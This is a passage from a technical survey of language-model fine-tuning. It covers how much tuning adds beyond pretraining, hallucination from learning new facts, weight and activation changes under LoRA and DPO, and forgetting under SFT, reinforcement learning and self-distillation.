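| School maths (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
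| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On maths, the LIMA version was right 14.7% of the time but won 84.4% of comparisons, so at least 69.7% of all comparisons went to a wrong answer. The judge was evidently rewarding the chattier style. *Long Is More for Alignment*, by Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, also relied on judges, and found that training on the 1,000 longest responses in a standard dataset beat LIMA's careful selection. Long answers may be good training data, but judges also tend to favour them. LIMA's human comparisons are reasonable evidence about chat but poor evidence about reasoning.

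Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full training set (7,500 problems for maths). It is unclear whether the extra examples taught a new skill. If a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten and a tuned model solves it in six, tuning may have made an existing skill more reliable rather than taught a new one, and average accuracy cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

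### How much information does tuning add?

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the hypothesis never required a few examples to produce the best possible score. They restate it in terms of program length. For a model with weights θ and a task T, let

C(T, δ | θ)

be the length in bits of the shortest program that can use the model and score at least δ on the task. The hypothesis then claims that this length is small for many tasks that would need a very long program without the model. Nobody can compute the shortest length, so the researchers looked for short programs, containing a compressed prompt, compressed training data or an adapter. Each one they found gives an upper limit.

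The untuned models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program the size of a small image file reached 78.4%, and the largest programs did little better. Accuracy can still keep rising with more data, because the last few percentage points can require far more information than the first fifty.

By the same measure, the base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, whereas the version with full post-training gained almost nothing from programs longer than about one kilobyte. With a smaller model, SmolLM3, post-training also raised the best score any program reached from 58.4% to 82.8%. Part of this gain may come from GSM8K's training problems, which the developers of both models included in post-training.

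A short program could still teach a model new abilities, however, because program length measures information, and a model can also improve through practice. For example, a few lines of code could have a model practise arithmetic for a month, checking its answers with a calculator, and the model might end up able to solve problems it could not solve before.

### What do long reasoning traces teach?

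Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on reasoning, by Ye and colleagues and by Muennighoff and colleagues, as evidence that a few examples can be enough. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), Yu, Liang and colleagues studied what a model learns from such examples. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, then trained base models separately on the 22,222 solutions with the right answer and the 25,778 with a wrong one.

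Models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones, and the result held for both the usual loss and the probability-based loss behind DFT. The models trained on wrong solutions also improved on the problems in their training set. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 points on those problems, compared with 23.3 after training on right solutions, so it had not simply memorised the wrong answers.

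The variety of problems mattered little too. Correct solutions selected from 128 attempts at each of 500 problems worked about as well as those selected from four attempts at each of 16,000 problems. The total number of attempts was the same, so this does not show that fewer solutions would be enough.

Yu and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces mainly teach behaviour, such as breaking a problem into parts and continuing to work through it step by step. In support, they report substantial gains from training only on problems that the base model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. But a solution with a wrong final answer can contain pages of correct mathematics, so the experiment shows only that the final answer matters little. It also makes habits harder to distinguish from skills, because a model that has learned to keep working may solve problems it used to fail, which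 looks the same on a test as a new skill.

An invented task gives clearer evidence, because the base model cannot have practised it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 2,048 worked solutions to the relabelled arithmetic problems described earlier. The version that learned only to work forwards solved nearly all the problems that required finding a result, but only 60 to 65% of those that required finding the starting number. Reinforcement learning did not improve its performance on the second kind. In every run, reinforcement learning only selected and strengthened methods that SFT had supplied, and produced no new ones.

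SFT can therefore teach a procedure, although this one combines a table of symbols with arithmetic that probably appeared in the pretraining data. The figfont puzzles may be a better example of a new skill, since ordinary SFT taught a model to solve some of them even though the base model had assigned the training answers extremely low probability. None of these studies shows tuning producing a skill unrelated to anything in pretraining, which would be hard to prove.

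### New facts and false answers

Tuning works worst for teaching new facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first measured which facts Google's PaLM 2-S base model already had. They collected 170 answers to each question, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, varying the prompt across ten sets of worked examples. If none of the answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts.

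The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 epochs the model had learned everything in the training set, and its accuracy was lower the more unknown facts the set contained. A simple formula fitted the results well:

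accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model had learned, and U is the same share for unknown facts. The predicted accuracy is 44.2% if the model learns a set of only known facts, and 36.4% if it learns one that is half unknown.

The damage was clearest on questions that the base model always answered correctly. After training on unknown facts alone, accuracy on these questions was 95.6% at the best stopping point but 55.8% after 50 epochs. Training only on facts the base model always got right led to lower overall accuracy (40.5%) than training on facts it got right only some of the time (43.6%).

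*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that later studies found the same effect in long answers and in ordinary instruction data. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that training on facts about new people quickly damaged what a model had learned about others, and that mixing old facts back in helped only partly. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), adding a few known facts late in training reduced false answers.

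Putting a new fact in the prompt can work better than training on it. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B was pretrained, and asked questions that required knowing the event and reasoning one step further. A version of the model already trained on multi-step questions answered 55% correctly after fine-tuning on the events, and 71% when the event was in the prompt instead.

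In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that the false answers arise because new facts interfere with similar old ones. A more common explanation is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it has the information. Kaplan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on invented facts about entities with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes. The model forgot more real facts as the number of new facts with realistic names grew, but it forgot almost nothing when the entities had codes, even after a million new facts. The result with codes also makes a shortage of storage space an unlikely cause. The experiment does not fully rule out a habit of guessing, because a model might guess only when a question resembles those it trained on, and real place names look nothing like codes.

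When Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak. They reduced the drop to about 2 points by first training the model on known facts for one epoch, then adding a KL penalty that kept it close to that version. The model still learned nearly as many new facts.

With only its attention layers trained, the model learned to answer in the right format but picked up just 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on other known facts stayed at 93%. On 15,000 Alpaca examples, attention-only training raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 38.8% to 47.2%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary SFT. Accuracy on known facts ended 0.9 points below its peak, compared with 7.4 points for ordinary SFT. The model could thus acquire most of the new response habits while learning hardly any new facts.

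## What changes in the weights and activations?

Researchers often can't tell from behavioural tests whether a model has learned a new skill or just uses an old one more reliably, so they also compare its weights and activations (the vectors it computes as it processes a text) before and after training. Both usually change by small amounts, and most of the debate is about which changes matter.

### How to compare two versions of a model

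Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is their dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths. The score is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. When two vectors of equal length have this similarity, the difference between them is still about 28% as long as either vector.

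For weight matrices, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u and v, called singular vectors, have length 1. Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along its v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and adds the result to the output along u. The pieces are ordered from largest singular value to smallest, so the first few have the strongest effect. If the top singular vectors look much the same after training, training has adjusted existing directions, but if one is unlike any in the original matrix, training has added a new direction.

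Activations are hard to interpret because each vector mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation h, the strengths of the features are

c = ReLU(Mh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and M and b are the SAE's own weights. The SAE then rebuilds the activation from c. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the features, which leaves most features at zero. Researchers label a feature by examining the texts in which it is strong, such as program code or refusals.

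### Stable activations, less stable features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fully fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model with 26 layers. Three were trained on 2,000 examples each, one on logical inference, one on school maths and one on refusals of harmful requests. The fourth was trained on 50 examples of tool calls. Chopra then ran the original and tuned models on the same test examples and passed both sets of activations through sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the original model. The table gives the similarity between the two sets, measured with an SAE that has about 262,000 features.

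| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The lowest figure is 0.509 in the paper's introduction but 0.557 in its results. Most of the change came early. After 400 inference examples, feature similarity at layer 22 had fallen to 0.740.

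Chopra concludes that meaning changes a lot even though the activations stay similar, but activation similarity and feature similarity are not on the same scale. These SAEs subtract a fixed vector from every activation before computing the features, and they set weak features to zero. Suppose training changes an activation from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The similarity of the activations is 0.99, but if the SAE subtracts the 10 and turns the other two entries into features, the similarity of the features is 0. A random change of the same size might lower feature similarity just as much, and Chopra does not report that comparison.

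Chopra also claims that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly affects early layers, based on a count of 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. However, the method flags unusual directions of change and then lists ten features for each, so these counts mean only that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarity scores suggest the opposite, since training on refusals changed layer 22 much more than layer 7, and changed layer 7 slightly less than inference or maths training did. The evidence that training disrupts code features even when the task involves no code is also weak, consisting of five features for maths and four for inference.

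Gemma 3 1B IT was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures the effect of further tuning and cannot show what turns a base model into an assistant. Chopra cites a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues as evidence that SAEs become unreliable after fine-tuning. But the post's title, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, suggests that most features survive even the larger change from base to chat model.

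### New directions in LoRA's weight changes

LoRA often matches full fine-tuning on a task, and He and colleagues cite evidence that it changes the model's token probabilities less, with the changes concentrated in places such as the start of sentences. However, its weight changes are easier to spot. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* compares the ten strongest singular vectors of each tuned matrix with every singular vector of the original. A tuned vector is called an intruder dimension if its highest similarity to any original vector is below a threshold. This can happen even though the original vectors together cover every direction. For example, in 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all 4,096 original vectors has a similarity of only 1/64 with each.

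LLaMA-2-7B had intruders after LoRA training on code or maths, at ranks up to 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on maths produced none, and full fine-tuning produced almost none. In the much smaller RoBERTa, trained at several learning rates, runs with more intruders showed more forgetting (rank correlation 0.97), but the number of intruders had no significant relation to accuracy on the task.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they changed the strength of the top intruder in each tuned matrix W′:

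W″ = W′ + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

The factor λ scales the intruder's strength, so 1 leaves it unchanged and 0 removes it. In a LLaMA-2-7B model trained on maths, a λ of 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting, but the control does not test whether weakening any other part of LoRA's change might also reduce it.

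Intruders can also accumulate. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn and merged the adapter into the weights after each, every task added more intruders. The LoRA models then forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model did, and those with low ranks forgot the most. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) instead reports that ranks from 1 to 32 lead to nearly the same forgetting if the tasks are different enough. It attributes this to LoRA's gradients lying almost entirely along one direction whatever the rank, though on real benchmarks forgetting still varied by 10 to 19% between ranks. Counting intruders may also be too crude, since *VeFA* (2025) found that layers with many intruders in a larger RoBERTa model did not always have strong ones.

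### Learning rate, initialisation and the size of the update

Why do some LoRA runs produce many intruders and others none? Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, argue that a new direction appears only when it is strong enough to stand out from those already in the matrix. For LoRA's update (α/r)BA, the condition is

(α/r) σ₁(BA) > θ

where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, and θ is a threshold calculated from the original matrix's singular values alone. The learning rate, α and the rank all affect the left side of this condition but not θ.

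With the same training settings and a rank of 256, 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B had intruders, compared with 8 to 17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and none in OLMo-2-7B. Xie and Alanwar then halved the learning rate for Mistral. They measured forgetting by the rise in perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) on Wikipedia text and by accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

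| Mistral-7B, trained on maths | Matrices with intruders | Rise in perplexity | HellaSwag | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 62.6 | – |
| Learning rate 0.0002 | 91% | 4.71 | 53.4 | 64.6 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 27% | 1.12 | 59.0 | 68.8 |

The lower learning rate removed most of the rise in perplexity without reducing maths performance. The same change made little difference to Qwen, which already had few intruder dimensions. So the damage depends on the base model and the learning rate as well as the choice of LoRA.

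The formula predicts a matrix's threshold to within a factor of two 82% of the time. Assigning every matrix the median threshold of its adapter does so 83% of the time, although a developer could not know that median before training. The formula is better at telling matrices apart. Given one matrix with intruders and one without, it correctly identifies the one with intruders about 89% of the time. Intruders consistently appeared at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than the formula predicted.

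Xie and Alanwar also tried to separate the effect of intruders from the total size of the update. At twice the trained strength, applying the update only to Mistral matrices past their predicted threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340. An update of the same total size in the other matrices raised it to 39. But the comparison was lopsided, because 221 of Mistral's 224 adapted matrices were past the threshold. Qwen had a more even split, 143 to 53, and updating the matrices past the threshold raised perplexity only about 1.6 times as much as updating the others. Lowering α equally in every layer also protected Mistral about as well as setting it layer by layer. For a developer, keeping the whole update small seems to matter more than finding the worst matrices.

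Full fine-tuning avoids intruders because it spreads its change across many directions. In Qwen and Llama, the change to a typical matrix covered roughly 345 to 385 directions, and the strongest new direction was 100 to 200 times too weak to cross the threshold. Full fine-tuning still usually causes more forgetting than LoRA after a single task, so intruders cannot be the only cause of forgetting.

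The starting values of A and B may matter too. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that changing the random seed made no difference, and that intruders also appeared with PiSSA, which uses different starting values. But *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) found that, in a simplified network learning two tasks in turn, LoRA's standard starting values led to severe forgetting of the first task, while different starting values prevented it. That analysis does not directly address intruders, and its result may not hold for full-sized language models.

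*OPLoRA* (2025) attributes forgetting to updates that overwrite the strongest original directions, and recommends keeping updates at right angles to them. This explanation and the intruder account can both be right, despite the apparent contradiction, because an intruder only has to differ from each original vector individually. For example, an equal mixture of the 100 strongest original vectors has a similarity of 0.1 with each, so it would count as an intruder, yet it lies entirely within the space that *OPLoRA* is designed to protect.

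### DPO leaves the unwanted behaviour in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic, meaning less likely to produce insults and obscenities. The output of a feedforward layer in this model is a sum over its neurons:

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

Each neuron contributes a fixed vector v, multiplied by an activation m. The activation is high when the layer's input points the same way as another of the neuron's vectors, k. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, which gave them a direction for toxicity. They then found the neurons whose v was closest to that direction, and most of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely.

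DPO training on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke abuse. The toxic vectors barely changed, and every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic neurons activated less, because small changes in earlier layers had shifted their input away from their k vectors.

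Much of this shift came from nearly inactive neurons. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. DPO had moved many v vectors away from the direction of the shift, and multiplying by a negative activation reverses that change. For example, an activation of −0.1 times a change of −0.02 adds 0.002 in the direction of the shift, and thousands of neurons can contribute in this way.

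The researchers then multiplied the k vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, and toxicity returned to 0.458. The model had therefore kept its ability to produce toxic text. The test does not show that DPO worked by avoiding these neurons, because amplifying them would probably make any version of the model more toxic.

Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's changes are small and widely spread because the method penalises moving away from the reference model. That penalty may not be needed to produce such changes, because full fine-tuning with ordinary SFT has no such term and also made small, widely spread changes in Xie and Alanwar's experiments.

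Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation on four base models. In each untuned model, they changed only the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons, setting them to their values after DPO. This reduced toxicity by only 2.5% to 24% as much as DPO does. If these neurons explained DPO's effect, the two reductions should have been about equal. The table also shows two other interventions on the untuned models.

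| Model | Untuned | Toxic neurons changed | Toxicity direction subtracted | Small edits to many neurons | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.310 | 0.203 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.350 | 0.125 | 0.191 |

DPO shifted the activations of neurons throughout the feedforward layers. Just over half of these neurons then contributed less to toxicity, and the rest contributed more. Yang and colleagues divide the first set into four groups, according to whether a neuron's vector v points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation is positive or negative. Giving all four groups their post-DPO activations reproduced most or all of DPO's effect. The four groups together contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, so this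 result explains less than it seems to.

The small edits are a better test, because they use no information from the DPO model. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, lowering the contributions that pointed towards toxicity and raising those that pointed away. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did on all four models, although the generated text overlapped a little less with real Wikipedia articles. So a single direction for toxicity contains enough information to reproduce the drop in toxicity, even though no small group of neurons does.

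### Is DPO equivalent to a steering vector?

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations while the model runs, to push its output towards some behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a common way to find one by taking the difference between the activations associated with two opposite behaviours. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO itself works like a steering vector, changing how a model behaves but not what it believes.

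The toxicity results partly support this. In the four models tested by Yang and colleagues, subtracting one fixed vector at the last layer reduced toxicity by 50% to 94% as much as DPO did. The exact percentages mean little, because subtracting a larger vector would have lowered toxicity further and made the text worse. Similar results also don't prove that DPO works by the same mechanism.

Toxicity may also be an unusually easy case. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works best when the differences between pairs of activations all point roughly the same way. A preference for polite text over obscene text could well produce this pattern. A general preference for better answers might require brevity for one prompt and more detail for another, and no fixed vector could supply both. Even toxicity looked less simple when Yang and colleagues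 described it with three directions in GPT-2 medium, because many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another.

A fixed vector adds the same change everywhere, so it can't reproduce any variation around the average change in activations. Chopra's SFT experiments give some idea of what it would miss. Chopra subtracted the average change and measured how much of the remaining variation lay along a single direction. The share was 68 to 89% at layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17 to 33% at layer 22. Nobody has shown that DPO follows the same pattern, but Yang and colleagues found its largest effects on toxicity in the late layers.

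In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues use preference data to choose which SAE features to adjust for each prompt, without changing any weights. This improved MT-Bench scores on two Gemma models and a Qwen model and gave competitive results on AlpacaEval. Adjusting activations alone for each prompt can therefore capture some general preferences, but this does not show what DPO does inside the same models.

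## What does fine-tuning damage, and does the method decide it?

Training a model on one task often makes it worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. By 2025 several teams had concluded that supervised fine-tuning causes far more forgetting than reinforcement learning because it trains the model on text the model didn't generate. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, traced much of that forgetting to the learning rate and batch size instead. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and there is less evidence on which methods prevent this.

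### How researchers measure forgetting

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measures the gain, which is the rise in accuracy on the new task, and the drop, which is the average fall in accuracy on a set of other tasks. Suppose training raises a model's science score from 34% to 69%, while its coding score falls from 60% to 56% and its maths score from 72% to 70%. The gain is 35 points and the drop is 3.

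For a model that learns N tasks in turn, *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses backward transfer:

BWT = Σ (a(i, N) − a(i, i)) / (N − 1)

Here a(i, j) is the accuracy on task i after training on task j, and the sum covers every task except the last. A negative value means forgetting.

The measured damage depends heavily on the choice of tests. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks. At the highest learning rate, scores on tests with free-form answers, such as code, maths and refusals, fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on multiple-choice tests fell by only 3 to 8. A low score also doesn't prove that the model has lost the underlying knowledge. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average drop of 33.2 points, but one model's maths accuracy rose from 40.6% to 65.0% even though it failed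 to follow instructions about format.

### RL's Razor: staying close to the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool calls, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best scores on older abilities that each method achieved at each level of new-task performance. As new-task performance rose, these scores barely changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was maths.

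The team then looked for something that would predict forgetting under either method. The best predictor was the KL divergence

KL(π₀‖π)

averaged over prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the starting model and π the tuned one. They tested it most thoroughly on a small network that looks at a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so "0" and "8" are both correct for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and forgetting meant getting worse at that. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

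Two equally accurate models can differ in this respect. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the starting network gives "4" a probability of 0.3, "8" 0.2, "0" 0.1 and the odd digits 0.4 in total. Discarding the odd answers and rescaling the rest gives 50%, 33% and 17%, and the divergence of this distribution from the original is −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51. If the training labels are always "0", the network is just as accurate, but the divergence is −log 0.1 ≈ 2.30.

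Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that keeping only a model's own correct samples gives the fully correct distribution closest to the original model. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning converges to the closest fully correct policy. They call this "RL's Razor", after Occam's preference for the simplest explanation. The theorem measures closeness by KL(π‖π₀), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), but in the digit experiment KL(π‖π₀) predicted forgetting almost as well (93%).

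### Is on-policy training the cause?

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could affect how much a model forgets. It trains on the model's own answers, and it makes wrong answers less likely. *RL's Razor* tested which difference matters by training models on science questions with four methods. GRPO retained old abilities well, and so did a method that only imitates the model's own correct answers. SFT and SimPO both did worse, although SimPO also makes wrong answers less likely. Training on the model's own answers (on-policy data) therefore seemed to be what preserved old abilities.

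Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written in advance still caused a lot of forgetting, but generating fresh answers at the start of each epoch reduced it substantially.

The paper also offers a theoretical explanation. SFT minimises KL(target‖model), which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to any demonstrated answer. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model‖target), which lets a model concentrate on some good answers and ignore others. Reinforcement learning might therefore be expected to cause more forgetting, and its objective did so in a simulation with a single bell curve. Once the new behaviour was mostly learned, the curve had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old behaviour, compared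 with 0.64 under the SFT objective. With separate curves for old and new behaviour, the SFT objective removed 0.12 of the overlap, while the reinforcement learning objective left the old curve largely intact. The explanation therefore works only if a language model can change its new behaviour separately from its old behaviour, as the two-curve simulation assumes.

*RL's Razor* gives evidence that on-policy training is not essential for limiting forgetting. In the digit task, the researchers calculated which correct labels would move the model least, and ordinary SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. By this account, forgetting depends on how far the model moves, and on-policy training is one way to limit that movement.

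Reinforcement learning can also cause a lot of forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images and text, on five recent tasks in turn. With GRPO, average accuracy on these tasks fell from 59.3%, measured just after training on each, to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. On 11 general tests, the original model averaged 59.5, the GRPO model 53.1 and the SFT model 44.9.

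A KL penalty on the new task's prompts made the model learn less and did not reliably protect older tasks. Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence has to be small on the old tasks' prompts, which developers often no longer have. The new task's prompts are a good substitute only if they resemble the old ones. Their method instead discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and raised final accuracy on the five tasks to 67.3%. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also starts from the observation that KL divergence on outputs does not fully predict forgetting. It reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits than SFT but learned the new task more slowly.

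### Self-distillation: on-policy training from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and many datasets contain only example answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a way to train on-policy from such examples, called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). It uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the prompt and writes an answer. The teacher sees the prompt and a demonstration, and gives its own probabilities for every next token along the student's answer. The loss for an answer of n tokens is

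L = KL(q₁‖p₁) + KL(q₂‖p₂) + … + KL(qₙ‖pₙ)

where pₜ is the student's distribution for token t and qₜ the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

The method depends on the model making good use of a demonstration in its prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right tool call 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. The teacher also diverged less from the starting model than a model trained with SFT did (0.68 compared with 1.26).

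Models trained with SDFT learned science, tool use and medical reasoning better than those trained with SFT, and forgot much less. SDFT also taught facts well, which ordinary tuning does poorly. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the SDFT model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly and 98% of indirect ones, compared with 80% of each for SFT. When Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, was trained on medical answers without any reasoning, SFT cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it to 43.7%.

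SDFT used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. It did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to learn much from a demonstration in its prompt. It beat SFT by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion. It also struggled to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons first. A more basic problem is that the researchers chose each rival method's settings only by its score on the new task. Those settings may have caused much more forgetting than others that would have scored almost as well.

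### Choosing settings for retention as well as gain

Joshi and colleagues tested this possibility, first on the tool-use task. SFT with a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 64 gave the best new-task score. Reducing the rate to 0.00001 and the batch size to 16 lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points on earlier abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. A developer who looked only at the new-task score would have chosen the settings that caused more forgetting.

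The experiments in *Retaining by Doing* include similar cases. The table shows the change in points on the new task, then the average change on other tasks.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
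| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Gentler settings removed most of the forgetting in all four cases. GRPO kept a modest advantage on the smaller model. GRPO might do better still with tuning, because the team searched for better settings only for SFT and based GRPO's settings on the original study.

Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, and found that SFT then learned less, even with ten epochs instead of two. The two results may disagree because the training setups differed. Chen and colleagues trained on the starting model's own answers, while Joshi and colleagues also reduced the batch size. In their MMLU experiments they cut it from 128 to 16, which gives eight times as many updates per epoch.

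For the main comparison with SDFT, the team chose the settings that maximised the gain minus the drop, using separate validation questions where possible. The drop is averaged across nine kinds of ability, including safety.

| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

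The two methods were nearly level on science and tool use, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam. If a developer accepts a drop of up to 3 points, SFT can gain only 7.3 points on that exam, compared with 18.5 for SDFT. In the bar exam experiment, SFT also cut the model's maths score by about 19 points, and SDFT by only 2. Results were similar for a 14-billion-parameter model.

### What remains of the on-policy claim

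These results show that a model can learn from outside demonstrations without forgetting much, so on-policy training is not required. They are weaker evidence against the idea that on-policy training helps. SDFT gave good results over a wider range of learning rates than SFT, and its performance usually dropped less when the rate was too high. On the bar exam, where SFT could not learn much without forgetting, SDFT gave a better trade-off between the two even when both methods were tuned.

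SDFT still needs tuning for retention. On science, choosing settings by the new-task score alone raised SFT's gain by 2.2 points and its drop by 7.1, compared with about 1.3 and 3.2 for SDFT. Joshi and colleagues estimate that SDFT's training also costs 1.9 times as much as SFT's, so a developer who used SFT could spend the savings on trying more settings.

The study did not repeat the comparison in *RL's Razor*, which is less open to this criticism because it traced each method's best trade-off instead of picking a single model. The *RL's Razor* result should hold if its SFT runs included low enough learning rates and small enough batches. It could also be compatible with the newer results, since gentler SFT may simply produce a smaller KL divergence from the original model. Joshi and colleagues found that neither changes in the weights nor the training loss predicted severe forgetting,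 but they did not report KL divergence on the new task, which would be an obvious next thing to measure.

A low learning rate is also only a partial solution. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that it reduces forgetting but needs many more updates. Mixing in text that the model had generated before fine-tuning allowed fast training with almost no forgetting, unless the model had little capacity left. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a lower rate did more harm over a short run. After one epoch on reasoning traces, Qwen3-14B-Base's IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 0.00005 and to 40.5% at 0.00001. The model may have been only partway through learning a new way to answer.

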